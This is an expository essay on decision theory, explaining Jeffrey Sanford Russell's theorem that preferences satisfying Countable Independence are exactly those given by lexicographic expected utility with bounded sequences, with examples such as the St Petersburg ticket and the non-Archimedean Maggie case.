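# Jeffrey Sanford Russell on non-Archimedean preferences over countable lotteries

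## The question Russell asked and the axioms it involves

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when the results are uncertain. The standard account, expected utility theory, gives each possible outcome a number called its utility and ranks uncertain options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms ranks options as if by expected utility, so the theory can start from preferences instead of utilities. Two of these axioms matter here. Independence concerns replacing one part of an uncertain option with something better. Continuity, in effect, rules out one thing being infinitely better than another.

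In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2020) asked which rankings remain possible if we drop Continuity and extend Independence to options with infinitely many parts. Russell proved that they are exactly the rankings that expected utility produces when utilities are bounded sequences of real numbers, possibly infinitely long, that are compared at the first entry where they differ. This technical paper appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in May 2020. In its philosophical companion, *Infinite Prospects*, an essay that came out in 2021, Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue that rational preferences should obey the infinite form of Independence.

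### Lotteries, mixtures and preference orders

An outcome is anything that might result from a choice. A lottery assigns each outcome a probability between zero and one, and the probabilities sum to one. A ticket with a 20% chance of $10 and an 80% chance of nothing is a lottery with two possible outcomes. Now suppose a game tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays one dollar for each toss. This lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes. It pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $3 with probability 1/8, and so on.

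The set of outcomes may be of any size, but a lottery in this sense can give positive probability to only countably many of them, meaning no more than could be put in a possibly endless list. This is because at most one outcome can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can have a probability above 1/3, and fewer than *n* can have a probability above 1/*n*. Listing the outcomes above 1/2, then any new ones above 1/3, then 1/4 and so on therefore includes every outcome with positive probability. The framework excludes a spinner that could stop at any point of a circle, where each point has probability zero.

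A mixture is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Suppose ticket *A* gives a 20% chance of $10, ticket *B* gives a 60% chance of $10, and both give nothing otherwise. If a fair coin decides which ticket someone gets, their overall chance of $10 is ½ × 20% + ½ × 60% = 40%. This mixture, written ½*A* + ½*B*, is the lottery with a 40% chance of $10 and a 60% chance of nothing. Mixtures can also have countably many parts, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … that sum to one.

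Treating the two-stage and the one-stage lottery as the same is a substantive assumption. Russell and Isaacs say the framework assumes that only the probability of each outcome ultimately matters for preference, so two tickets that depend on different coins but offer the same prizes at the same odds count as one lottery. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2009 that this assumption conflicts with unbounded utilities, given some further assumptions that look modest. Russell and Isaacs find the result interesting but don't think it threatens their project, because their own axiom already excludes unbounded real utilities.

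A preference order ranks all the lotteries over a given set of outcomes. *A* ≲ *B* means that *B* is at least as good as *A*, and *A* < *B* means that *B* is strictly better. The ranking must be transitive (if *A* ≲ *B* and *B* ≲ *C*, then *A* ≲ *C*) and complete (for any *A* and *B*, *A* ≲ *B* or *B* ≲ *A*). Both works assume completeness, which is a strong demand, without defending it.

### From Independence to Countable Independence

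Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a 30% chance of tea, and otherwise water, to a 30% chance of coffee, and otherwise water. Independence is the general rule behind this judgement. For any lotteries *A*, *B* and *C*, and any probability *p* greater than zero and no greater than one:

*A* < *B* if and only if *p**A* + (1 − *p*)*C* < *p**B* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

The common part *C* makes no difference to the comparison. Russell restates the axiom in a form that he labels (D), following the economist Peter Hammond. Take two mixtures with the same finite list of probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, one with parts *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ and the other with parts *B*₁, …, *B*ₙ. If *A*ᵢ ≲ *B*ᵢ for every *i*, then

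*p*₁*A*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*A*ₙ ≲ *p*₁*B*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*B*ₙ,

and the preference is strict if some *B*ᵢ with positive probability is strictly better than its counterpart.

The two forms are equivalent for complete and transitive rankings. Independence implies (D) because the parts can be swapped one at a time. By Independence, replacing *A*₁ with *B*₁ and keeping the other parts fixed cannot make the mixture worse, and the same holds for each later swap. By transitivity, the mixture after all *n* swaps is therefore no worse than the first. Conversely, (D) implies Independence because the two mixtures in the statement of Independence are a case of (D) with two parts, one of them shared.

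Countable Independence, Russell's (D*), drops the word "finite". If *A*ᵢ ≲ *B*ᵢ for every *i* in an endless list, then

*p*₁*A*₁ + *p*₂*A*₂ + *p*₃*A*₃ + … ≲ *p*₁*B*₁ + *p*₂*B*₂ + *p*₃*B*₃ + …,

again strictly if some part with positive probability is strictly better. The swapping argument cannot establish this. After any number of swaps infinitely many of the old parts remain, and although their combined probability shrinks towards zero, nothing in Independence prevents those leftovers from deciding the comparison. So when there are infinitely many outcomes (D*) is a genuinely stronger axiom. There are rankings that satisfy Independence and violate it, among them the ones that give rise to the St Petersburg game, a gamble better than every prize it could pay.

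(D*) is easy to confuse with outcome dominance, a weaker and less controversial principle that covers only the case where every part is a single outcome. Under outcome dominance, one lottery is at least as good as another if their outcomes can be matched up, probability for probability, so that the first lottery's outcome is always at least as good as the second's. Russell and Isaacs chose the name "Countable Independence" partly to keep the two principles apart, since Hammond's D stood for "dominance".

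In one example, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and *n* is the number of tosses. The lottery Steady pays $*n*. The lottery Swing pays $2*n* with probability one third and otherwise nothing. A cautious person might, for every *n*, prefer $*n* for sure to a one-third chance of $2*n*. Outcome dominance does not rank the two lotteries for this person. Swing does not dominate Steady, because Steady always pays something and Swing pays nothing two times in three. Steady does not dominate Swing either, because it has a lower chance of paying $4 or more. Steady pays that much only if *n* is at least 4, which has probability 1/8, while Swing does so with probability 1/6, which is the one-half chance that *n* is at least 2 times the one-third chance that Swing pays. Countable Independence implies that this person prefers Steady, because they prefer Steady's part for every value of *n*.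 The finite rule does not imply this, since any division of the two lotteries into finitely many parts leaves infinitely many differences inside at least one part.

The classic motive for comparing lotteries part by part comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) describes a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property and believes that the next presidential election bears on how attractive the purchase is. He finds that he would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat was. So he decides to buy, without knowing who will win. Savage called the principle behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle, and wrote that, with the possible exception of the assumption that preferences form an ordering, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds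 such ready acceptance".

Russell applies the same reasoning to a question with countably many possible answers. Let *E*₁, *E*₂, … be events of which exactly one will happen. Someone who prefers to buy given each of these events seems to have a strong reason to buy. If *E*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ, and buying amounts to the lottery *A*ᵢ once *E*ᵢ has happened, then buying as a whole amounts to the mixture *p*₁*A*₁ + *p*₂*A*₂ + …. Provided that both conditional and unconditional preferences between acts follow preferences between the corresponding lotteries, the extended sure-thing principle implies (D*). Russell and Isaacs add that the derivation needs enough events for every mixture of lotteries to correspond to some way of dividing up an actual option.

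A sceptic could accept Savage's principle without accepting the infinite version. Many truths about finite collections fail for infinite ones (every finite set of numbers has a largest member), so the similarity between the two principles proves little. But the businessman's reasoning does not seem to depend on how many candidates there are. Russell and Isaacs also point out that questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary. Before someone looks out of a window, there is no finite list of everything they might see and exactly how it might look.

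Other objectors reject the finite principle as well. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends people who care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread overall, and who may therefore accept outcome dominance but refuse to compare gambles part by part. Russell and Isaacs do not try to refute this position. Their argument has force only for people who already accept orthodox expected utility theory in finite cases.

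### The Archimedean axiom

Utilities measure how much better one thing is than another, but a preference order can express such comparisons without assigning numbers to outcomes. For example, relative to a baseline of an evening at home, a week at the seaside is ten times as good as a cinema ticket if a one-in-ten chance of the week, and otherwise the evening at home, is exactly as good as the ticket for sure. One lottery is infinitely better than another, relative to a baseline, if every positive chance of the first, and otherwise the baseline, is better than the second for sure.

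The Archimedean axiom excludes this by requiring that, whenever *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than a baseline *C*, some positive probability *p* is small enough that *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* is no better than *B*. Given Independence, the axiom is equivalent to Continuity, which requires some mixture of *A* and *C* to be exactly as good as *B*. The Archimedean axiom is named after a property of the real numbers, which is that adding any positive number to itself enough times will exceed any other number.

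Someone who would not accept any risk of death in return for a dollar violates the Archimedean axiom. Few people seem to be like that, since most will readily cross a road to save a little money. But Russell is concerned with rationality, and a preference is not irrational just because few people have it. He finds strong arguments for (D*) and none as strong for the Archimedean axiom, which may be "merely a technically convenient simplification". He cites Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* on this point.

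One argument for the axiom offers more than convenience. Suppose that infinite value is a single number, +∞. Any positive fraction of +∞ is still +∞, so a one-in-a-million chance of an infinitely good outcome has the same expected utility as that outcome for sure, even though the sure thing is plainly better. James Joyce argued in 1999, drawing on work by Alan Hájek, that assigning infinite utility to any lottery violates dominance reasoning in this way. Russell and Isaacs reply that the argument defeats only one crude model of infinite value. They think the right lesson, which they credit to Hájek, is to find a model in which the chance is worth less than the certainty.

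Russell has a second reason for leaving out the Archimedean axiom. Infinity causes two kinds of trouble in decision theory. One comes from utilities that are all finite but have no upper limit, as in the St Petersburg game. The other comes from outcomes of infinite value, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal salvation outweighs any earthly stake. A theorist who assumes the axiom excludes the second kind from the start and cannot see how the two are related. Hájek and Harris Nover had suggested in 2008 that giving up the axiom might avoid the St Petersburg difficulties. Russell considers this a natural mistake, because (D*) excludes the first kind of trouble whether or not the axiom holds, and does not exclude the second.

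### The theorems before 2020

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. A preference order over these lotteries satisfies Independence and Continuity exactly when we can assign each outcome a real-number utility so that the better of two lotteries always has the higher expected utility. The utilities can be unbounded without causing problems, because a sum of finitely many terms always has a definite value.

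With countably many outcomes, the sum that defines expected utility may have no finite value, and the stronger axiom (D*) has a stronger consequence. David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick's *Theory of Games and Statistical Decisions* (1954) and Hammond's 1998 survey of expected utility contain the main result. A preference order satisfies both (D*) and the Archimedean axiom exactly when expected utility represents it and the utilities are bounded, meaning they all lie between two fixed real numbers. One direction is easy to verify. If utilities are bounded, every lottery has a finite expected utility, and the expected utility of a countable mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. Raising the expected utility of some parts and lowering that of none therefore raises the average.

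This result encouraged the view that a rational person's utilities must be bounded real numbers. Russell calls this view "an overreaction", because the conclusion depends on the Archimedean axiom as much as on (D*).

Other theorists had already worked without the axiom for finite mixtures. The mathematics came from Hausner and Wendel's *Ordered vector spaces* (1952) and a paper on multidimensional utilities that Hausner wrote for the RAND Corporation the same year. As Russell summarises their results, any preference order that satisfies Independence can be represented in a vector space with a lexicographic order. This order ranks points by the first coordinate at which they differ, just as a dictionary orders words by the first letter at which they differ. Each lottery corresponds to a point in the space, and a mixture of two lotteries to a point on the line between them. If one outcome is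 infinitely better than another, it differs from the baseline in an earlier coordinate than the other does.

In *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971), Fishburn gave a simpler and more direct derivation. Fishburn grouped the intervals between worse and better lotteries into classes and showed that these classes account for the hierarchy of coordinates. The study also covers the case where finitely many real coordinates are enough to represent every utility. In 2016, D. Borie proved a theorem of this type for preferences that need not be complete.

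Fishburn applied the theory to lotteries with countably many outcomes as well as to finite ones, but the earlier work lacked a constraint on countable *mixtures*. Independence alone permits lexicographic rankings that violate (D*), and neither Fishburn nor Borie considered which ones a rule for infinite mixtures would exclude. The theorem about bounded utilities does not carry over directly, because without the Archimedean axiom there may be no real-valued utilities to bound. Russell set out to find the condition that replaces boundedness when value can be infinite.

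## The St Petersburg gambler: a ranking the axiom rules out

Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the St Petersburg game in 1713, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. The dealer flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected payout is ½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + …, or $1 + $1 + $1 + …, which has no finite total. The traditional puzzle is that a person who maximises expected winnings should pay any price to play, although hardly anyone would pay much. Russell and Isaacs raise a different problem, that some players have no right price to pay.

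### A ticket without a fair price

Their example is Lin, who values money linearly: a second million dollars is worth as much to her as the first. She ranks lotteries with finitely many outcomes by their expected payout, and she respects outcome dominance for all lotteries, including infinite ones. Lin has to decide what to bid on eBay for a ticket to play the St Petersburg game.

Lin starts with a shortened game that pays nothing if the first *n* flips all land tails. Each of its *n* prizes adds one dollar to the expected payout, so the game is worth *n* dollars to her. The full ticket pays the same as the shortened game if heads comes up within *n* flips, and pays something instead of nothing if it doesn't. By outcome dominance, the ticket is worth more than *n* dollars. Since this is true for every *n*, the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum.

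The ticket is not worth an infinite amount either. Suppose Lin owns a painting that she would not sell for any finite sum. The ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, so the painting is better than anything the ticket could pay, and by outcome dominance she should not swap it for the ticket. Anything Lin could bid is too little if some finite sum is at least as good, and too much if it is better than every finite sum. Only another uncertain option, such as a second St Petersburg ticket, could be worth the same.

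Some lotteries lack a fair price for a trivial reason. A bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and no coin has that value, but a mint could produce one. Russell and Isaacs's Extended Outcome Principle requires that we could fill every gap in this way. A ranking satisfies the principle if we can find a set of "extended outcomes", and a ranking of the lotteries over them, that meet three conditions:

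- Every original lottery *L* has a counterpart *u*(*L*) among the extended outcomes, and the counterparts stand in the same order as the lotteries.
- If we replace each outcome of *L* with its counterpart, the resulting lottery is exactly as good as *u*(*L*).
- The new ranking obeys Independence and outcome dominance.

Lin's ranking cannot meet these conditions. Lin prefers the ticket, *T*, to each of its prizes, so *u*(*T*) would have to be better than each of the counterparts of $2, $4 and so on. By outcome dominance, *u*(*T*) for sure would then be better than a lottery over those counterparts with the ticket's probabilities, but the second condition requires the two to be equally good.

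This result counts against a common way of extending decision theory, which is to measure utility with a richer kind of number. The real numbers can't express the ticket's value, and systems that contain infinitely large quantities, such as the hyperreals and the surreals, don't help either. If some rule assigned every lottery a value in such a system and ranked lotteries correctly for Lin, those values could serve as extended outcomes, but no extended outcomes fit her ranking. Russell and Isaacs say this is bad news for certain decision theorists but not obviously for Lin. She can still say how the ticket compares with everything else.

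### Why Countable Independence excludes the ticket

The ticket is an improper lottery: it is better than every outcome it could yield. This is enough to violate Countable Independence, because we can describe the ticket as a mixture in two ways:

*T* = ½($2) + ¼($4) + ⅛($8) + …

*T* = ½*T* + ¼*T* + ⅛*T* + …

The first line describes the game. The second describes a lottery in which every prize is a ticket for the game, which reduces to *T* when you multiply and add the probabilities. Lin prefers *T* to every prize in the first mixture ($2, $4, $8 and so on). Countable Independence then implies that the second mixture is better than the first, so *T* would have to be better than itself. Reversing the preferences gives the same contradiction for a lottery that is worse than all its outcomes.

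Ordinary Independence is enough for this proof when a lottery has finitely many outcomes, so it already excludes finite improper lotteries. Savage wanted to exclude the infinite ones too. Goodsell (2023) points out in *Unbounded Utility* that one of Savage's axioms requires the value of an uncertain option to lie between the values of its possible outcomes, and that Savage recognised that this conflicts with unbounded utility.

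Money is not essential to the example. A doubling sequence is an endless list *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃, … in which everything is better than some baseline and each member is at least twice as good as the one before, so that a fair coin flip between it and the baseline is at least as good as the earlier member for sure. Russell proved that no preference order satisfying Countable Independence contains such a sequence, a condition that he and Isaacs call Limitedness. The proof uses the sequence to build a new St Petersburg lottery:

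*W* = ½*A*₁ + ¼*A*₂ + ⅛*A*₃ + …

To show that *W* is better than *A*₁, we can count how much each part improves on the baseline. The first part is worth half of *A*₁. Because *A*₂ is at least twice as good as *A*₁, a one-quarter chance of *A*₂ is worth at least another half of *A*₁. Together these two parts match *A*₁, and all the later parts are extra. Matching *A*₂ takes four parts, the chances of *A*₂, *A*₃, *A*₄ and *A*₅. These chances are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and since the prizes at least double while the chances halve, each part is worth at least a quarter of *A*₂. Matching *A*₃ takes eight parts, and matching *A*ₙ takes 2ⁿ. Because the list never ends, there are always enough parts, with more left over.

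These matching steps need only the finite rule. There are infinitely many spare parts, but each is better than the baseline, so by Countable Independence *W* is better than a lottery that gives the baseline in their place. Hence *W* is better than every *A*ₙ. *W* is also a mixture of copies of itself, so, like the ticket, it would have to be better than itself. If the *A*ₙ are themselves lotteries, *W* need not be better than every outcome they might yield, but the contradiction requires only that *W* be better than each *A*ₙ.

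A list in which each item is *infinitely* better than the last is also a doubling sequence, because any positive chance of an item, with the baseline otherwise, beats the item before it. A lottery that gives every item on the list some positive chance is therefore better than all of them, whatever the exact probabilities.

None of these proofs uses Continuity, so giving it up does not help. Hájek and Nover had a good reason to look for new axioms in *Complex Expectations* (2008). Terrence Fine had shown that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite price for the St Petersburg game, which conflicts with the dominance reasoning that Lin follows. But Lin has already given up Continuity. For her, a one-in-a-million chance of the ticket is better than $1 for sure, because it is better than the same chance of the game shortened to two million flips, which is worth $2. A similar calculation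 works for any positive chance, so the ticket is infinitely better than a dollar.

A related mistake in the other direction is to treat an argument against unbounded utility as an argument against infinite utility. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* gives an example from the economist Robert Aumann, who argued that if utilities were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some prize would be so good that a gamble offering it with that probability would be better than a long and happy life. This argument does not work against someone who gives a long and happy life infinite value and thinks that nothing is better.

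### The ticket swap

Russell and Isaacs use a second story to show how violating the axiom might harm Lin. She bids low but still wins the auction, getting ticket *A*. She then sees a Craigslist post from someone in Long Beach who has another St Petersburg ticket, *B*, which depends on a different coin. The owner has bad memories of *B* and will trade it, plus $100, for *A*. After paying $50 for the round trip, Lin would have *B* + $50, which she prefers to *A*, so she sets off.

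On the porch she learns from her phone that the *B* coin landed heads on its fourth flip, so ticket *B* pays $16. The trade would now bring her $116, but ticket *A* is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps *A* and goes home $50 poorer.

The number 16 makes no difference, because ticket *B* was bound to pay some finite sum and Lin would have kept *A* whatever it was. Her plan to go and then keep the ticket is dominated, since staying at home was certain to leave her $50 better off. She prefers *A* to *B* given any result for *B*, and *B* to *A* given any result for *A*, so the extended sure-thing principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

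The story assumes that *B* + $50 is better than *A*. This is clear if both tickets count as the same lottery, but the result of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane calls that into question for unbounded utilities. Russell and Isaacs don't need the assumption. If *B* + $50 is not better than *A*, then by completeness *A* is at least as good as *B* + $50, so *A* + $50 is better than *B*, and the story works with the tickets swapped.

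One argument for Countable Independence, then, is that it protects people from choosing dominated plans merely because they have learned something. The same argument is familiar as a defence of Savage's finite principle. In idealised conditions, people who obey the finite principle never end up with a dominated plan, and anyone who violates it will end up with one in some situation. These conditions include being able to tell exactly what new information one has received. The infinite version differs only in allowing questions with infinitely many possible answers.

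A second argument concerns the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1966 that someone who maximises expected utility never does better, by their own standards, by refusing free information before a decision. Lin does better by refusing it. When she arrives in Long Beach, she would get *B* + $50 if she traded without looking at her phone, but she will end up with *A* − $50 if she looks. She should therefore be willing to pay any sum below $100 not to find out what *B* is worth.

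The third argument comes from Frank Arntzenius, who in 2008 described a friend who shares your beliefs and utilities but then learns something more. The friend isn't allowed to say what it is, but may tell you what to do. Surely you should follow the advice. Whatever the result of *B*, a friend who had seen it would advise Lin to keep *A*, and Lin knows this before she leaves home. Yet she prefers a firm commitment to trade over letting an informed friend decide.

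### Objections

Perhaps nobody could be in Lin's position. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the St Petersburg game a liar, since no one has an indefinitely large bank. Goodsell replies that the player needs no guarantee of payment. The chance that the dealer pays may shrink as the prize grows, if it shrinks slowly enough. For example, if the dealer pays a prize of $2ⁿ with probability 1/*n*, the expected payout is $1 + $½ + $⅓ + …, which still has no finite total.

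Another defence is that Lin should have planned better. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will prefer later and takes it into account now, so Lin would stay at home because she would foresee keeping ticket *A*. Russell and Isaacs answer with a variant in which the owner of *B* will come to Lin's house unless she pays $50 to prevent it. At the meeting Lin will learn what ticket *A* pays, and may then trade it and $100 for ticket *B*. She foresees that she will accept, since *A* will by then be worth only some finite sum. The meeting would therefore leave her with *B* − $100. She now prefers *A* − $50, so she pays to avoid the meeting. But this plan is dominated, because she could have met the owner and refused to trade, keeping *A* without paying anything.

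A "resolute" chooser makes a plan at the outset and carries it out even when it no longer looks attractive. This would work for Lin, who would hand over ticket *A* as planned and come home with $66 after paying for the ride. Russell and Isaacs think this gives up on decision theory for every choice except the first. Their reply is brief, and a defender of resolute choice would say that carrying out a good plan is itself rational. But this defence would apply equally well to people who violate the finite rule.

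The most radical objection is that rationality makes no demands across time. On this "time-slice" view, which Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have defended, Lin at home and Lin on the porch are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who each choose sensibly but end up with a result that is bad for both. Russell and Isaacs reply that this objection, too, would undermine the usual case for the finite rule. They also doubt that their argument depends on time, because it can appeal to what Lin endorses doing in each hypothetical case instead of what she later does. The adviser argument doesn't seem to me to need a later self either, because the friend can know the result while Lin is still at home.

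The objection most specific to infinity comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she must leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. For each piece, taking it is better than leaving it, whatever she does with the others. If she therefore takes every piece, she is expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require people to choose dominant options.

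Russell and Isaacs accept that Eve has done nothing especially blameworthy by choosing a dominated plan, since every plan open to her is worse than some other. If she takes finitely many pieces, she could have taken one more. Lin, however, has three plans, and the one that dominates hers is not itself dominated. Her case also differs from those in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, which describes people whose preferences have no obvious defect but who are vulnerable to a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Those examples require an endless sequence of choices, while Lin makes only two.

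Arntzenius and colleagues also give an example with only two choices. The amounts on two tickets are already fixed, and whatever one ticket pays, the other is worth more on average. If the first pays $4, the second pays $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, an average of about $4.57. In the first round, you learn the first ticket's amount and may spend a cent to receive the second ticket's value minus the first's. You then forget that amount, learn the second ticket's, and may spend a cent on the reverse exchange. Each offer is attractive when you receive it, but accepting both costs you two cents for certain. Arntzenius and colleagues say that here "the rational person is punished" for being unable to bind their future self. Russell and Isaacs point out that this is the time-slice view again. If a sure loss is no sign of irrationality when each step is reasonable, the same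 holds when there are only finitely many possibilities.

Their general reply is therefore that the objections that apply to Lin apply equally to people who break the finite rule. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who accepts the finite rule *because* of the arguments about plans, information and advice. Such a person needs a reason to stop at finite cases, and none of the objections provides one.

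Other people may accept the finite rule for different reasons. Russell and Isaacs acknowledge that some of the standard arguments for it do not extend straightforwardly to infinite cases. These include arguments from long-run results and from sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate the problem with bets on a coin that is flipped until it lands tails. The first bet wins $3 if this happens on flip one. The second loses $4 if it happens on flip one and wins $9 if it happens on flip two. The third loses $10 on flip two and wins $21 on flip three, and so on. Every bet has a positive expected value, but someone who takes them all loses exactly a dollar whenever the coin lands tails. Judging each bet favourable does not commit anyone to accepting all of them. Someone who adopted the finite rule only to avoid finite packages of losing bets can therefore consistently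 reject the infinite rule.

Parity also concerns only the reasons in favour of the two rules, and the infinite rule has a drawback that the finite one lacks, because it forbids preferences that look harmless. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Methuselah, who says he prefers any positive chance of extra years of life, however small, to a sure dollar, provided there are enough of those years. If no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar, his preferences contain a doubling sequence. Countable Independence therefore rules them out, and some lottery over finite lifespans will lead him into the same trouble as Lin. Goodsell accepts that consequence and develops a consistent theory with unbounded utility and only the finite rule, a project continued in *Decision theory unbound* (2024). Russell and Isaacs find Methuselah's preferences reasonable and the trouble serious. They are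 not sure what to think, and say it is entirely reasonable to be suspicious of Countable Independence.

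## The aquarium, the park and home: a ranking with infinite value that the axiom allows

Lin and Methuselah get into trouble because the things they value keep doubling in value without end. Russell and Isaacs use another character, Maggie, to show that infinite value need not cause this trouble. Maggie can spend the day at the aquarium, the park or home. She prefers the park to home, and she values the aquarium infinitely more than the park, relative to staying home. She would therefore give up a certain trip to the park for any positive chance of going to the aquarium and otherwise staying home.

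### Maggie's ranking

We can write each of Maggie's lotteries as a pair (*q*, *p*), where *q* is the chance of the aquarium and *p* the chance of the park. Whatever probability remains is the chance of staying home. Maggie compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal:

- (0.01, 0) is better than (0, 1). A 1% chance of the aquarium beats the park for sure.
- (0.2, 0.5) is better than (0.2, 0.1). The chances of the aquarium are equal, so the park decides.
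- (0.21, 0) is better than (0.2, 0.8), although it leaves a 79% chance of staying home and the other lottery leaves none.

Real-number utilities cannot represent this ranking. If home has utility 0, the park 1 and the aquarium *v*, then a one-in-*n* chance of the aquarium has expected utility *v*/*n*. That chance beats the park however large *n* is, so *v* would have to be greater than every whole number, and no real number is.

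No rule can assign real numbers to these lotteries so that better lotteries always get higher numbers, even if the rule doesn't use expected utility. For each *q* between 0 and 1/2, such a rule would leave a gap between the numbers for (*q*, 0) and (*q*, 1/2). Gaps for different values of *q* could not overlap, because Maggie prefers every lottery with a higher *q* to every lottery with a lower one. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1/2. But we can list all the fractions, and no list contains all those real numbers.

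Maggie's ranking nevertheless contains no doubling sequence. With home as the baseline, a 1% chance of the park can double to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, but the next doubling would pass 100%. To continue, she has to switch to a chance of the aquarium, perhaps one in a million. That chance can double 19 times, to about 52%, and then the series ends because Maggie likes nothing better than the aquarium. Smaller starting chances make the series longer, but it always ends. The argument extends to other baselines.

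### The representation theorem

Maggie's pairs are a simple case of Russell's theorem, which also allows much longer sequences. Ordinals number the entries, beginning 1, 2, 3, … and continuing past all the finite numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Any collection of ordinals has a smallest member, so two different sequences, however long, always have a first entry at which they differ.

Theorem 1 says the following. Let *X* be any set of outcomes. A preference order on the lotteries over *X* satisfies Countable Independence if and only if, for some ordinal α, there is a function *f* from these lotteries to sequences of length α, with every entry between −1 and 1, such that:

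- *A* ≲ *B* exactly when *f*(*A*) ≤ *f*(*B*) in the lexicographic order.
- *f*(*p*₁*A*₁ + *p*₂*A*₂ + …) = *p*₁*f*(*A*₁) + *p*₂*f*(*A*₂) + … for every countable mixture.

Every lottery is a mixture of its outcomes, so the second condition determines the value of every lottery once each outcome has a sequence. We can therefore construct a ranking by assigning each outcome any sequence of numbers between −1 and 1, as long as all the sequences have the same length. The value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the first entries, then of the second entries, and so on. Of two lotteries, the better one has the larger average at the first entry where they differ. In Maggie's case, home is (0, 0), the park is (0, 1) and the aquarium is (1, 0), so a lottery's averages are its probabilities of the aquarium and the park, which are the pairs we started with.

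The limits −1 and 1 are chosen for convenience. Each entry only needs some upper and lower bound across the outcomes, because multiplying that entry by the same positive number in every sequence leaves the order unchanged.

The recipe guarantees Countable Independence. Suppose that each part *B*ᵢ of one mixture is at least as good as the corresponding part *A*ᵢ of another. If any parts with positive probability differ from their counterparts, there is an earliest entry at which some of them do. The two mixtures have equal averages at every earlier entry. Any such counterparts that differ at this entry were equal at all earlier ones, so *B*ᵢ has the higher number. The mixture of the *B*ᵢ therefore has the higher average at this entry and is better. If no parts with positive probability differ, the mixtures are equally good. The argument needs bounded entries so that the averages exist, and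 ordinals so that there is an earliest difference.

### How the proof constructs the sequences

The harder half of the proof starts with a ranking and finds sequences that fit it. Russell first extends the ranking from lotteries to the differences between them. For example, exchanging a day at home for a day at the park corresponds to a function that assigns +1 to the park, −1 to home and 0 to the aquarium. Such functions belong to the vector space ℓ¹(*X*), which contains every function on the outcomes whose absolute values have a finite sum. That sum is the size of the function.

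If the values of a function add up to zero, the function is a positive multiple of the difference between two lotteries, and it counts as positive if the first lottery is better than the second. A function also counts as positive if its values add up to more than zero. One function ranks above another if the first minus the second is positive. Independence ensures that adding the same function to both, or multiplying both by the same positive number, never changes their order.

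Countable Independence implies that a countable mixture of positive vectors, each of size at most 1, is also positive, so the argument against doubling sequences of lotteries applies to these vectors too. It follows that every level of value has a largest scale. More precisely, every subspace contains a vector *e* at least as great as all the vectors of size at most 1 in that subspace. Otherwise, for any vector in the subspace, we could find one of size at most 1 that was more than twice as great, then another more than twice as great as that, and so on for ever.

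Russell next treats vectors as identical if the difference between them has zero value, since exchanging one lottery for an equally good one gains nothing. For this to work, worthless vectors must not be arbitrarily close to a vector *v* of positive value. Suppose *u* is worthless and the size of *v* − *u* is 1/1000. Since *v* − *u* is worth as much as *v*, multiplying it by 1000 gives a vector of size 1 that is worth 1000 times as much as *v*. A closer *u* would give a larger multiple. But the vectors that are not infinitely greater than *v* form a subspace with a largest scale of its own, which limits the multiple and therefore how close *u* can be to *v*.

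The largest scale *e* is now the unit of measurement. For each vector *x* there is exactly one real number *r* such that *x* and *re* differ by less than every positive fraction of *e*. This number is the first entry for *x*. If *x* has size at most 1, it lies between −*e* and *e*, so its first entry lies between −1 and 1.

The vectors whose first entry is 0 are infinitesimal compared with *e*. They form a smaller subspace, whose own largest scale gives the second entry. The vectors that are infinitesimal at that scale give the third entry, and so on. If some vectors are infinitesimal at every finite step, they give entry ω, and the process continues from there. Each step leaves out at least the unit it used, so eventually only zero remains and the process ends at some ordinal α.

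Each measurement applies only to its own subspace, but the Hahn–Banach theorem extends it to the whole space within the same bounds. The extension preserves the order because a positive vector's first non-zero entry is always the one for that vector's scale, and that entry is positive.

For Maggie, the first measurement depends only on the sum of a vector's values. That sum is 1 for every lottery, so we can ignore that measurement. The next measurement gives the chance of the aquarium, and the last gives the chance of the park.

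Russell also extends the theorem to superconvex spaces, in which an abstract operation for mixing countably many elements replaces probabilities over outcomes.

### Which hierarchies are possible

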